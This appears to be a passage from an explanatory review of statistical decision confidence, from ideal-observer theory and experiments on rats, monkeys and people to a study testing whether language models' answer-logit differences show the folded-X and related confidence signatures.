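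It could also come from the length of the sequence. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, examined a popular method that averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each trace by its lowest window. A long trace has more windows, so its lowest one tends to be lower even if the model is no less confident overall. Mallappa sampled 16 traces for each of 500 math problems from a small open reasoning model. Ranking the traces by length alone worked at least as well as ranking them by the confidence score, and after controlling for length, the score carried no information about correctness. Confidence did fluctuate more rapidly from token to token in wrong traces, but the difference was too weak to improve a vote among the traces. The study covers one small model on two math benchmarks, and larger models may behave differently, but any trace-based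 confidence score should be shown to outperform length alone.

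## How an ideal observer computes the probability of being correct

A calibrated score can come from good evidence or from a shortcut, and you can't tell which from accuracy counts alone. Neuroscientists had a similar problem with animals, which can't report how sure they are. Their theory, called statistical decision confidence, starts from an ideal observer, an imaginary decision-maker that makes the best possible use of noisy evidence. They worked out how its confidence would vary with task difficulty and with whether its choice was right, then looked for the same patterns in rats, monkeys and people.

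### From noisy evidence to a probability

Suppose a listener hears clicks in both ears and has to say which side is clicking faster. The experimenter sets the strength of the evidence, written Δ, which is positive when the right side is faster and negative when the left side is. Hearing is noisy, so the listener has only an internal value, the latent decision variable *d*:

*d* = Δ + noise

The listener answers "right" if *d* is positive and "left" if it is negative. *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence* (Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs, 2016) defines confidence as the probability that the choice is correct, given the internal evidence and the choice. When *d* alone determines the choice, confidence is P(correct | *d*).

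In the simplest case, Δ is either +1 or −1, equally often, and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The height of this curve at a distance *x* from its center is proportional to e^(−*x*²/2). At a given *d*, the height is therefore e^(−(*d*−1)²/2) if the right side is faster and e^(−(*d*+1)²/2) if the left side is. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that the right side is faster, e^(2*d*). The probability that the listener's choice is correct is then

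P(correct | *d*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2|*d*|))

When *d* is 0, the listener is guessing and the formula gives a 50% probability of being correct. The probability rises to 73% when |*d*| is 0.5 and 95% when |*d*| is 1.5. These values assume that both sides are equally likely to be faster. If the right side were faster on 90% of trials, the odds in its favor would be nine times higher, and the listener should answer "right" for any *d* above −1.1.

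The formula has the same form as the one for computing confidence from two answer logits, with 2|*d*| in place of |LD| ÷ *T*. This similarity makes the answer-logit difference a natural candidate for a language model's *d*, but it doesn't show that the logit difference behaves like *d*.

An ideal observer is always calibrated. Hangya and colleagues prove this for any kind of noise and any rule for turning *d* into a choice.

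### Why the latent decision variable is enough

Kumaran and colleagues describe *d* as a sufficient statistic for the probability of being correct, meaning that once *d* is known, nothing else in the observer's evidence would change that probability.

Suppose the listener hears two separate bursts of clicks from the same source, with independent noise, and they produce internal values of 0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying the odds gives e^(1) × e^(3) = e^(4), or a probability of 98%. Two values of 1 would give the same probability because it depends only on the sum, which makes the sum a sufficient statistic. The larger value alone is not sufficient, because if it is 1.5, the other could be 0.5, which gives a probability of 98%, or −1.5, which cancels it out and gives 50%.

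A signal that always rises when *d* rises, such as 3*d*, keeps all the information in *d*. But to turn *d* into a probability, the observer must also know how far apart the two possible values of Δ are and how noisy its hearing is. A brain region could therefore carry *d* perfectly without the animal computing a probability.

### Four signatures

An experimenter can't observe *d* directly, but the theory predicts how *d* relates to the strength of the evidence, the choice and whether the choice was correct. Kumaran and colleagues arrange these predictions as four signatures, from weakest to strongest. We can derive them by letting Δ vary from trial to trial and holding the standard deviation of the noise at 1.

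The weakest signature is that choices follow the evidence. The listener answers "right" whenever *d* is above zero, which happens on 16% of trials at Δ = −1, 50% at Δ = 0, 84% at Δ = 1 and 98% at Δ = 2. Psychologists call the curve through these points the psychometric function.

The signal also has to encode which side the evidence favors and how strongly. The noise averages out to zero, so the average *d* at each strength is Δ. A signal that reads out *d* should therefore rise steadily, though not necessarily linearly, as the evidence moves from favoring the left to favoring the right. A crude score could pass both tests as long as it kept the stimuli in the right order.

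The third signature compares trials with the same Δ. Noise makes *d* large on some of them and small on others, and the size of *d* should predict which choices are correct. For a positive Δ, accuracy at a given |*d*| is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2Δ|*d*|))

At Δ = 1, choices with a |*d*| of 0.5 are correct 73% of the time, and those with a |*d*| of 1.5 are correct 95% of the time. A signal that reflected only the trial's difficulty could not predict this difference, because it would be the same for right and wrong choices on equally difficult trials. Hangya and colleagues prove more generally that, at any one difficulty, high-confidence choices are more accurate than low-confidence ones whenever accuracy depends on *d*.

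The strongest signature is the folded-X pattern. On correct trials, stronger evidence pushes *d* further from zero. On errors, the noise has to be large enough to outweigh the evidence and carry *d* to the wrong side of zero. When the evidence is strong, noise rarely carries *d* much past zero, so |*d*| is small. The averages are

mean |*d*| on correct trials = Δ + φ(Δ) ÷ Φ(Δ)

mean |*d*| on errors = φ(Δ) ÷ (1 − Φ(Δ)) − Δ

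Here φ(Δ) is the height of the bell curve at Δ, and Φ(Δ) is the area under the curve to the left of Δ, which equals the observer's accuracy.

| Evidence strength (Δ) | Accuracy | Mean size of *d*, correct trials | Mean size of *d*, errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

On a graph, the lines for correct trials and errors start at the same point and then separate, like the right half of an X. The error line is harder to measure because, at Δ = 2 for example, an experimenter needs about 4,400 trials to collect 100 errors.

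Hangya and colleagues also predict the confidence at the point where the lines meet. Suppose every strength of evidence is equally common, from none to strong enough that mistakes are very rare. When Δ is 0, noise still produces some value of *d*, which the observer can't distinguish from the effect of real evidence. Its confidence on these neutral trials is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, so it averages 75%, although only half of its choices are correct.

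The observer is perfectly calibrated across all trials, even though this looks like overconfidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy appears only when the experimenter sorts trials by a difficulty that the observer can't see. Hangya and colleagues point out that even an ideal observer can show the hard-easy effect, which matters for interpreting it.

### Evidence from rats, monkeys and people

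*Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence* (Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues, 2008) used these patterns to look for confidence in rats. The rats smelled mixtures of two odors and went left or right depending on which odor was stronger. The researchers found confidence-related signals in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region involved in predicting outcomes. Lak and colleagues (2014) used how long a rat would wait for a delayed reward as an implicit report of its confidence. *A computational framework for the study of confidence across species* (2014), with rats as its case study, argues that elementary neural computations available to many species can produce confidence.

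*Metacognition in human decision-making* (2012) describes an experiment by Kiani and Shadlen in which monkeys watched a cloud of moving dots and looked at one of two targets to report the direction of motion. On some trials, a third target offered a smaller but certain reward. An ideal observer maximizing its average reward would take this sure bet whenever its confidence fell below a cut-off. If the sure reward were 70% of the reward for a correct choice, the cut-off would be 70% confidence, or a |*d*| of 0.42 in the example with Δ = ±1.

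In *Signatures of a statistical computation in the human sense of confidence*, Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs (2016) tested five people on the click task. The click rates ranged from 50 per second in each ear to 65 in one and 35 in the other. Over 22,427 trials, the participants chose a side, rated their confidence from 1 (a random guess) to 5, and then learned whether they were right. All five showed the folded-X pattern. When the two rates were equal, confidence averaged about 3.

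The pattern also appeared in a test of general knowledge, in which another 27 people judged which of two countries had the larger population, without learning whether they were right. The evidence was stronger when one population was many times the other. Confidence again rose with evidence strength on correct trials and fell with it on errors, though only 78.6% of the answers given the top confidence rating were right.

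To compare the click ratings with those of an ideal observer, Sanders and colleagues estimated each person's noise from their choices and simulated about 10 million trials. The simulation reproduced the main trends without fitting any parameter to the confidence ratings. The fit improved when they replaced each simulated confidence with a weighted average of the ideal value and a random one. The weight on the ideal value averaged 0.57, so the ratings followed the theory's patterns but with a lot of added noise.

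Sanders and colleagues also considered whether people used their response time as a measure of confidence. Faster responses came with higher confidence ratings. But on errors, confidence always fell as the evidence got stronger, while response time changed in different ways for different people. In an earlier experiment by Kiani and colleagues, people reported their choice and confidence with a single eye movement. As the evidence got stronger, confidence on errors fell for some people but stayed level or rose for others. Sanders and colleagues suggest that these people were still receiving evidence while forming their confidence.

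### Ideal observers that don't show the folded-X

The folded-X pattern depends on the observer not knowing how hard each trial is, as Hangya and colleagues state. Their proof requires each value of *d* to give the same confidence at every difficulty, so it applies when easy and hard trials come in random order, but not when an experimenter groups trials by difficulty and the observer learns what to expect.

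If an observer knows the size of Δ on each trial but not its sign, its confidence is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2Δ|*d*|)), the formula for accuracy at a fixed strength. At Δ = 0.5, 1 and 2, the average |*d*| on errors was 0.64, 0.53 and 0.37. An error with these values would have a confidence of 65%, 74% and 82%. Confidence rises even though the internal evidence gets weaker, because a small *d* is more informative when the two possible values of Δ are further apart.

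*The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence* (Rausch and Zehetleitner, 2019) studies observers who have partial knowledge of the difficulty. Its example is a driver reading a traffic light in heavy rain, who can see both a color and how much the rain is blocking the view. In the paper's simulations, the observer receives two noisy signals, one about the right answer and one about the difficulty. When the difficulty signal is accurate, confidence rises with evidence strength on both correct trials and errors, which the paper calls the double increase pattern. As this signal gets noisier, confidence on errors rises less steeply with evidence strength and eventually falls, producing the folded-X pattern again.

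Using the difficulty signal also made confidence a better predictor of correctness when that signal was accurate, and never made it worse. The folded-X pattern can therefore disappear because an observer's confidence has improved. In many experiments, people can see the difficulty directly, because researchers vary an image's contrast or how long it stays on the screen.

Rausch and Zehetleitner also describe Adler and Ma's finding that an ideal observer's confidence on errors need not fall if the stimulus makes one answer likely but not certain. Suppose patterns tilted far to the right usually belong to category A but occasionally to category B. An observer who clearly sees a strong right tilt will answer A with high confidence and sometimes be wrong. These errors come from unusual examples, not from noise that barely pushed *d* across zero, so |*d*| can be large.

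The 75% prediction fails even more easily. Rausch and Zehetleitner found that it doesn't hold when an experiment has only a few levels of difficulty or leaves out very easy trials, and most earlier studies that relied on the folded-X used a few fixed levels. The average rating of 3 that Sanders and colleagues found is also hard to compare with 75%, because the middle of a five-point scale doesn't correspond to a fixed probability.

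### Signals that show the folded-X without being probabilities

In the table above, |*d*| shows a folded-X pattern even before it is converted to a probability. Any signal that rises with |*d*| will show the same pattern in the same experiment, whether or not its values match the chance of being correct.

Hangya and colleagues illustrate this by simulating an ordinary statistical test. On each of 10 million trials, they drew 20 numbers from each of two bell curves, used a t-test to judge which curve had the higher mean, and took 1 minus the test's *p*-value as the confidence. As the means moved farther apart, this confidence rose on correct trials and fell on errors. Hangya and colleagues present this as evidence that their predictions hold across different kinds of statistics. But 1 minus the *p*-value isn't the probability that the choice is correct, so a folded-X can't show that a signal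 is a posterior probability.

The match between people and the ideal observer in Sanders and colleagues' experiments has the same limitation. The simulated confidences were converted into ratings from 1 to 5 so that each rating was used as often as the person had used it. If a person gave the top rating on 20% of trials, the 20% of simulated trials with the highest confidence also got the top rating. This step depends only on the order of the simulated confidences, so before any random component was added, an observer that rated |*d*| directly would have received the same ratings as one that computed a probability.

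The folded-X pattern also can't be used to distinguish an exact calculation from a good approximation. *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence* (2024) describes a simplified way to estimate confidence from evidence, time and choice. Over a million simulated trials, the method's ranking of choices correlated at 0.99 with their ranking by the true probability of being correct. The paper uses the folded-X as one of its further checks.

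Even when difficulty varies at random and the observer can't see it, a folded-X rules out a signal that depends only on difficulty, since such a signal would rise equally on correct trials and errors. It also supports the claim that the signal rises with the latent decision variable. Kumaran and colleagues make this claim about answer logits, which they call monotonic readouts of such a variable.

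### Telling a posterior from raw evidence

If the noise and the set of stimuli stay the same, an experimenter cannot tell whether people report a probability or the strength of their internal evidence, because every cut-off on one corresponds to a cut-off on the other. In the example with Δ = ±1 and unit noise, giving a high rating whenever the probability of being correct is above 88% is the same as giving it whenever |*d*| is above 1.

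The two rules can give different ratings when the reliability of the evidence changes and the observer knows it. With Δ still ±1 and noise with a standard deviation of σ, the probability of being correct is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2|*d*|/σ²)). If σ doubles from 1 to 2, the probability of being correct at |*d*| = 1 falls from 88% to 62%. Someone who reports probabilities should then raise the cut-off for the high rating to |*d*| = 4, while someone who reports raw evidence would keep it at 1.

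According to *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* (2018), an experimenter must vary both the value and the reliability of the stimulus to test whether people take their uncertainty into account on each trial. It also notes that Sanders and colleagues' experiment could not determine whether confidence is a Bayesian posterior probability. The paper's own results suggest that people may use simpler rules.

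*Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making* (Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) reports this kind of test with striped patches that tilted left or right. Changing the contrast changed the distance between the two bell curves of internal evidence. The paper illustrates this with curves that are 0.5, 1 or 2 standard deviations apart. The same internal evidence, one standard deviation from the midpoint, then gives odds of 1.6, 2.7 or 7.4 to 1. A person who reports probabilities should therefore move their cut-offs closer to the midpoint when the task gets easier.

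Twenty people took part in each of three experiments. Xue and colleagues measured how much the cut-offs moved between the hardest and easiest conditions by dividing the difference between the two values by their sum, ignoring signs, so a score of 0 means no movement. In their illustration, someone who reports raw evidence would score 0 on the evidence scale and 0.6 on the log odds scale, and someone who reports probabilities would have those scores reversed.

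| What people knew about difficulty | Movement on the evidence scale | Movement on the log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|
| Could only judge it from the contrast | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Saw a cue before each trial | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Did 120 trials in a row at one level, with feedback | 0.19 | 0.51 |

In all three experiments, the cut-offs stayed much more constant on the evidence scale than on the probability scale. Xue and colleagues also compared eight versions of a raw-evidence model with matching versions of a probability model, varying assumptions such as whether people sometimes respond at random. The raw-evidence model fitted better in every pair in every experiment.

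The first experiment is the weakest evidence against people computing probabilities, because even an observer who computes them should keep the same cut-offs when they don't know the difficulty. The third experiment is stronger evidence, but people's behavior changed with practice. In the first half, the scores were 0.24 on the evidence scale and 0.77 on the log-odds scale. In the second half, they were 0.47 and 0.52. Xue and colleagues still interpret the later pattern as closer to raw evidence, but the two scores are nearly equal. People may start by using raw evidence and partly learn to adjust it for difficulty.

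Other experiments don't settle what form a simpler rule would take. *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making* (2015) uses a task where a target appears in one of two time intervals, each of which produces an internal signal. Confidence could depend on the difference between the signals, on the chosen signal alone, or on the posterior probability. Signals of 5 and 4 have a smaller difference than signals of 2 and 0 but a larger chosen signal, so the first two rules would rank confidence differently. The 2018 comparison paper warns that the models may make similar predictions over the range of stimuli used in this study.

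Locke, Landy and Mamassian (2022), in *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence*, add rules based on visible cues to uncertainty to the evidence-strength and probability rules, and note that researchers rarely test the three kinds against each other. When there are more than two options, the posterior for the chosen answer doesn't show how probable the second-best answer is. If the best of three answers has a probability of 50%, the others might have 49% and 1%, or 25% each. *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* reports that people's confidence doesn't follow this posterior when they have several options.

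Xue and colleagues test the strict hypothesis that people know the statistics of the task and estimate the probability of being correct without error. Defenders of Bayesian accounts can reply that a person with mistaken beliefs about the task could still be estimating a probability. Xue and colleagues answer that their second and third experiments gave people cues, practice and feedback, and that a theory that allows any mistaken belief can fit any result.

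A more specific reply is to say in advance what the observer doesn't know. In *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021) modeled monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots and then wagered on their choice. The model predicted the monkeys' confidence and reproduced known gaps between confidence and accuracy, including the hard-easy effect.

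In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) trained deep neural networks to make decisions about realistic images and to estimate confidence. The networks reproduced several cases in which human confidence and choices diverge. Webb and colleagues attribute these cases to adaptation to the sensory input an observer normally receives. A rule for computing confidence that suits everyday scenes can therefore give poor probabilities for the striped patches used in experiments.

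These replies make it plausible that biased confidence still comes from inference. Even if they are right, the number a person reports can differ from the correct posterior for the task, so anyone who wants to use it as a probability would still need to check it against outcomes.

### Noticing one's own mistakes

So far, a single variable has determined both the choice and the confidence. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, call this a first-order account. It has trouble explaining the common experience of pressing the wrong button and immediately realizing it. If an observer uses *d* to pick the more likely of two answers, its confidence based on the same *d* is always at least 50%, so it can conclude that it guessed but not that it was probably wrong.

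In a second-order account, the choice and the confidence use separate but related signals. The observer evaluates its choice using the confidence signal and what it knows about how reliably it chooses. Suppose Δ is ±1, and each signal has its own unit noise. The choice signal is slightly positive, so the observer answers "right", but the confidence signal is −1.5. The confidence signal alone gives odds of 20 to 1 that the left side is faster. The choice is also evidence, because the observer chooses correctly 84% of the time, which gives odds of 5.3 to 1 in favor of "right". Together, the odds are about 3.8 to 1 against the choice, so the observer's confidence is 21% and it has good reason to think it made a mistake.

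The two signals disagree less often the more noise they share, and if they are identical, the account becomes first-order again. When their noise is independent, the confidence signal tends to favor the correct side even on errors, and more strongly as the evidence gets stronger. Confidence in a wrong choice therefore falls with evidence strength in a second-order account too, so a folded-X pattern can't distinguish the two accounts.

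A first-order account can explain how someone notices a mistake if evidence that arrives after the choice changes the sign of *d*. *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions* (2021) studied people who saw a sequence of tilted patches and judged which of two overlapping groups the tilts came from. People tended to settle on an answer privately before the sequence ended, but kept using the remaining patches to assess their confidence. Confidence can therefore depend on evidence that the choice did not use, even if both begin with the same signal.

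Recordings from monkeys suggest that the neural signal for a choice carries much of the information needed to compute confidence in it. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, recorded from neurons in the parietal cortex that accumulate evidence for a choice about moving dots. Shortly before the monkey reported its choice, the activity of these neurons carried information about whether the choice was correct. Zylberberg and Shadlen show that this information would produce the behavioral signatures of confidence seen in people. This makes a separate confidence signal less necessary for explaining those signatures, but it doesn't explain how someone can be sure they have just made a mistake.

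Many confidence experiments can't settle that question because of their rating scales. The lowest rating in Sanders and colleagues' click task meant a random guess, and the scale in Xue and colleagues' first experiment ran from 50 to 100. Neither scale let people report that they knew they had pressed the wrong button.

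## Whether answer logits behave like the ideal observer's evidence

The answer-logit difference (LD) is a natural candidate for a language model's latent decision variable *d*, but a large |LD| shows only that the model strongly prefers one answer. In July 2026, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether LD also varies from trial to trial as *d* should.

The researchers compared two hypotheses. One is that LD is a monotonic readout of *d*, meaning that it rises whenever *d* rises. The other is that LD is a heuristic preference score that mixes in irrelevant information or weighs the relevant information differently from an ideal observer. Calibration can't distinguish them, so the researchers looked for the ideal observer's four signatures.

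### Irrelevant detail in place of noise

The two stronger signatures depend on noise, but a network computes the same logits whenever it receives the same image. Kumaran and colleagues therefore made many images with equally strong evidence but different irrelevant details. For example, two images can have the same difference in contrast but different random speckle. The speckle acts as noise if it raises the model's internal evidence in one image and lowers it in the other. In moving-dot experiments, neuroscientists similarly fix the share of dots that move together and redraw the dots on every trial.

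With this substitute, a model that gets an image wrong will get it wrong on every attempt. A 90% confidence then means that the model is right on 90% of images with the same internal evidence.

### The tasks and the models

In the contrast task, the model compared two side-by-side patches of gray noise and chose the one with the higher contrast. The researchers rescaled each patch to match the intended contrast exactly. At the largest difference, one patch had a contrast of 0.48 and the other 0.08. The model answered with the letter M or V, and the letters swapped sides on half the trials so that a bias toward one letter wouldn't be mistaken for a bias toward one side.

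In the size task, the model saw two dark circles, one above the other, and answered "ABOVE" or "BELOW" to say which was larger. Each circle's position shifted at random by up to six pixels.

In the shape task, the model labeled a single figure, somewhere between a square and a circle, as "ANGULAR" or "ROUND". There is no objective boundary between angular and round, so Kumaran and colleagues estimated each model's own boundary and measured the strength of the evidence from that boundary. It lay 73% of the way from square to circle for Qwen and 38% for Gemma 3, so a shape halfway between would count as angular for Qwen and round for Gemma 3. A "correct" answer is one that agrees with the model's usual boundary, so the task tests whether the model is consistent more than whether it is right.

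Three of the models were small and open: Qwen2.5-VL 7B from Alibaba, and Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B from Google. They answered with a single letter or word and no written reasoning, so the researchers could read LD from the first token.

Gemini Flash 3, a Google reasoning model, needed a different procedure because an answer's probability is close to 100% once the reasoning trace has named it. Kumaran and colleagues let the model write its full trace, removed the last 10%, and asked the original question again with only the shortened trace as context. They computed LD from that answer. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the shortened and full traces.

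This readout still leaves out the uncertainty over which trace the model would write. A cut at 90% could also come too late, because in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, gpt-oss-20b usually settled on its answer to a math problem well before that point. Even so, Gemini's |LD| on the contrast task varied enough to help predict its mistakes.

### Results on contrast, size and shape

Qwen showed the two weaker signatures. Its choices followed the evidence in all three tasks, and its average LD rose in nearly a straight line as the evidence moved from one answer to the other.

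The third signature requires |LD| to predict mistakes among equally difficult images. For Qwen on contrast, the strength of the evidence alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.864, |LD| alone with 0.907, and the two together with 0.926. The table gives the same comparison for the two Gemma models.

| Model and task | AUROC, strength alone | AUROC, \|LD\| alone | AUROC, both |
|---|---|---|---|
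| Qwen, contrast | 0.864 | 0.907 | 0.926 |
| Gemma 3, contrast | 0.881 | 0.900 | 0.914 |
| Gemma 3, size | 0.612 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Gemma 3, shape | 0.740 | 0.771 | 0.810 |
| Gemma 4, contrast | 0.952 | 0.958 | 0.970 |
| Gemma 4, shape | 0.908 | 0.815 | 0.922 |

Adding |LD| helped in every row. A separate analysis sorted the images into four bins by strength and found that |LD| predicted correctness within bins for all four models. For Qwen, one more unit of |LD| multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.3 on size and 7.2 on shape. With only four bins, images in the same bin still differ in difficulty, which could explain part of this effect. The AUROC comparison is less open to that objection because it doesn't rely on the bins.

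For Gemma 4 on shape, strength predicted correctness much better than |LD| did, whereas an ideal observer's |*d*| should do at least as well as strength. If the strengths cover a wide range evenly, swapping Δ and *d* leaves the equations unchanged, so strength and |*d*| predict correctness equally well. The researchers also used extra images near the boundary, where strength varies little, and this favors |*d*|. Gemma 4's |LD| is therefore a poor measure of *d* in this task. One harmless explanation would be that the logits spread further for "ROUND" than for "ANGULAR". An |LD| of 5 would then correspond to different values of |*d*| for the two answers, even if LD always rose with *d*.

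Kumaran and colleagues tested for the folded-X pattern by fitting separate slopes of |LD| against strength for correct trials and errors. On Qwen's contrast task, the slope was +8.08 for correct trials and −1.11 for errors, so a 0.1 increase in contrast difference raised |LD| by about 0.8 when Qwen was right and lowered it by about 0.1 when it was wrong. Gemini also showed the pattern, with slopes of +13.84 for correct trials and −19.10 for errors on a standardized scale.

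Eight of the nine combinations of model and visual task showed the folded-X. The exception was Gemma 3 on contrast, where |LD| rose steeply on correct trials but stayed flat on errors. The analysis excluded a tenth combination, Gemma 4 on size, because the model was right only 50.9% of the time and mostly gave the same answer whatever the image. Excluding it is defensible, since answers that barely depend on the image reveal little about how a model weighs evidence. But the analysis kept Gemma 3's result on size, even though the task was a poor test for that model too, given its strong bias and 61% accuracy.

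Kumaran and colleagues call Gemma 3's flat error line neutral because it neither falls, as the theory predicts, nor rises. The shape of the noise could explain the flat line more specifically. The prediction that |*d*| falls on errors holds for bell-curve noise, whose large values become rare at an ever faster rate. Suppose instead that the probability of noise halves with each additional unit of size. An error at Δ = 1 needs opposing noise greater than 1, and an error at Δ = 2 needs opposing noise greater than 2, but the excess has the same distribution in both cases. The average |*d*| on errors is then the same at every strength, even for a perfect readout of *d*. Noise that comes from image details need not follow a bell curve, so the folded-X tests an assumption about the noise as well as the meaning of LD.

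### How a bias can imitate the signatures

A constant preference for one answer can produce both of the stronger signatures without any noise. In the size task, Qwen was biased against answering "BELOW". When the circles were the same size, its fitted curve put the probability of that answer at 12.5%, and the two answers became equally likely only when the lower circle's radius was about 6% larger.

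Kumaran and colleagues measure strength here as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the radii, and on that scale the bias is 0.08. Suppose a model's LD is this strength, counted as negative when the upper circle is larger, minus 0.08, and a positive LD means "BELOW". At a strength of 0.02, LD is −0.06 if the lower circle is larger, which is an error, and −0.10 if the upper one is, which is correct. At a strength of 0.06, LD is −0.02 for the error and −0.14 for the correct answer. |LD| is larger for the correct answer at both strengths, and as strength grows, it rises on correct trials and falls on errors. The graphs would therefore show a folded-X, even though the model's only flaw is a fixed bias toward "ABOVE".

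The fitted choice curves show how much this problem could affect each result. The last column below gives the curves' estimate of the chance that the model picks the right-hand patch, the lower circle or "ROUND" when the evidence favors neither answer. For an unbiased model, this would be 50%. Slopes can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the models' logits have different scales.

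| Model and task | Slope, correct trials | Slope, errors | Choice at zero evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, contrast | +48.7 | about 0 | 45% |
| Qwen, contrast | +8.1 | −1.1 | 38% |
| Gemini, contrast | +13.8 | −19.1 | 16% |
| Gemma 4, contrast | +58.5 | −12.8 | 92% |
| Qwen, size | +7.2 | −3.7 | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3, shape | +58.8 | −34.6 | 55% |
| Gemma 4, shape | +150.9 | −34.6 | 43% |

On the contrast task, the least biased model had the flat error line and the two most biased had clearer folded-X patterns than Qwen, as we'd expect if bias produced much of the effect. The shape task is evidence against this, because its strengths start from each model's own boundary, which removes most of the bias, and both Gemma models still showed a clear fall on errors. Kumaran and colleagues also reanalyzed Gemma 3's size results by scoring answers against the model's own boundary, and |LD| still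 predicted correctness within strength bins. Bias therefore doesn't explain the whole effect, but the contrast and size results would be more convincing if the folded-X were tested with the same correction.

### City populations

In the next experiment, the evidence came from memory instead of pictures. In each of 50,000 comparisons, Qwen received the names of two cities and answered A or B to say which had more people. The strength of the evidence was the logarithm of the ratio of the two populations. Sanders and colleagues had used a similar question about countries to test the ideal-observer model in people.

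Qwen got 61.8% right and picked A 65% of the time. The population ratio predicted its individual choices only weakly, presumably because what a model has learned about a city depends on more than the city's size. Still, average LD rose with the ratio, answers with larger |LD| were more often correct within strength bins, and the folded-X appeared, with slopes of +0.304 on correct trials and −0.145 on errors. Gemma 3 answered 100,000 questions, with each pair in both orders, and got 60.5% right. Its folded-X had steeper slopes (+0.678 and −0.589) even though it was less biased toward either letter than Qwen, which is further evidence that bias isn't the whole explanation. Adding the exact population ratio to the analysis alongside the strength bins hardly changed the effect of |LD|.

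The AUROC of |LD| was 0.59 for both models, so using it to find mistakes would work little better than chance. The AUROC is low mostly because the models' knowledge is poor. By the signal-detection calculation used earlier, an ideal observer that got 61.8% right on equally hard questions would have an AUROC of about 0.60. Qwen's logits therefore separated its right and wrong answers nearly as well as this observer would.

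Kumaran and colleagues describe their cities incorrectly. They say they drew 5,000 cities with more than one million people from Simplemaps' *World Cities Database*. The United Nations' *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* counts only 511 cities of that size worldwide and another 1,822 with between 250,000 and one million people, so the world's 5,000th largest city has fewer than 250,000. Simplemaps draws city limits differently, using the wider urban area where it has a population figure for one and the municipality elsewhere, but that is unlikely to account for a tenfold gap.

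Either the list was much shorter than 5,000, or most of its cities were much smaller than a million. With about 500 cities, each would appear in some 200 of the 50,000 comparisons, so one error about a city could affect many answers. The comparisons would then be far from independent, and a test that assumes independence would overstate the certainty of the result. With 5,000 cities, each would appear about 20 times, and the task would mostly test knowledge of obscure places. The results may well point in the same direction with either list, but someone repeating the experiment would need to know which one to use.

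### Blurred scenes

Kumaran and colleagues then tested a harder kind of question using CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes of simple solid objects. In the counting task, the model said whether two groups of objects were equal in number. In the existence task, it said whether the scene contained an object with two given attributes, such as a red sphere. They made the questions harder by blurring the images, and tested Qwen and Gemini, again cutting off Gemini's reasoning at 90%.

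| Model and task | AUROC, blur alone | AUROC, blur and \|LD\| | Slope, correct trials | Slope, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, counting | 0.666 | 0.726 | +0.346 | +0.059 |
| Gemini, counting | 0.632 | 0.703 | +1.180 | −0.089 |
| Qwen, existence | 0.774 | 0.825 | +1.218 | +0.019 |
| Gemini, existence | 0.673 | 0.703 | +0.623 | +0.136 |

Adding |LD| to the blur level raised AUROC by between 0.029 and 0.072. The researchers also controlled for features that might make a scene hard, such as the number of objects and how crowded they were, and |LD| still improved the predictions. But the folded-X had gone. As the images got sharper, |LD| rose on correct trials and stayed nearly level on errors. (The paper's text says that the error slopes were never negative, but its own table gives −0.089 for Gemini on counting.)

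The Qwen figures need some caution. Qwen leaned so strongly toward "yes" that Kumaran and colleagues analyzed only questions whose true answer was yes, where every "yes" is right and every "no" is wrong. A bias toward "yes" makes |LD| larger for "yes" answers and smaller for "no" answers, so |LD| would predict correctness even if it contained nothing else about the individual image. The counting analysis also used the same 1,000 questions at 34 levels of blur, so its 34,000 trials amount to far fewer independent observations. Gemini's results are better evidence that |LD| adds something beyond blur, because Gemini had no comparable bias and answered both questions whose true answer was yes and questions whose true answer was no.

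### Three explanations, and whether the theory could fail

Kumaran and colleagues give three reasons why a model might depart from the signatures. It may include irrelevant information in its decision variable, ignore relevant information, or combine its information in a way that breaks Bayes' rule. They say the CLEVR results can't show which reason applies, and that the missing folded-X isn't evidence against the theory.

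Their example of irrelevant information is a memory test. Suppose a model has to say which of two names appeared more often in a list, and "Zug" appeared five times and "Paris" three. The list favors Zug by 2, but familiarity from training favors Paris by 4, and the model can't separate the two sources. Its decision variable favors Paris by 2, so it answers "Paris" with some confidence. The experimenter sees a confident error on a trial with clear evidence, which is inconsistent with the folded-X. Yet the model may have computed its confidence correctly from the combined evidence.

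The example needs one more condition. If fame were unrelated to how often a name appeared in the list, it would act as extra noise, and the folded-X would still appear as long as the total noise followed a bell curve. A few extremely famous names would be enough to keep the noise from following one.

A model can also pass these tests while ignoring relevant information. One that compared only the top-left quarter of each contrast patch would discard most of the evidence and make more mistakes. But that quarter would still give a noisy measure of the difference in contrast, so LD could show all four signatures. Passing the tests therefore supports the claim that LD follows the noisy evidence the model extracted, but it doesn't show that the model uses the available evidence as well as an ideal observer with the whole image would.

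The general defense of the CLEVR result is that the folded-X follows from a particular process model, an account of how the evidence in a stimulus becomes a decision variable. In the contrast task, the experimenter controls the evidence, which ranges from "left is higher" to "right is higher." Blur removes information without favoring either answer, and nobody knows how it changes the model's internal evidence. Without a process model, there is no prediction for the results to refute.

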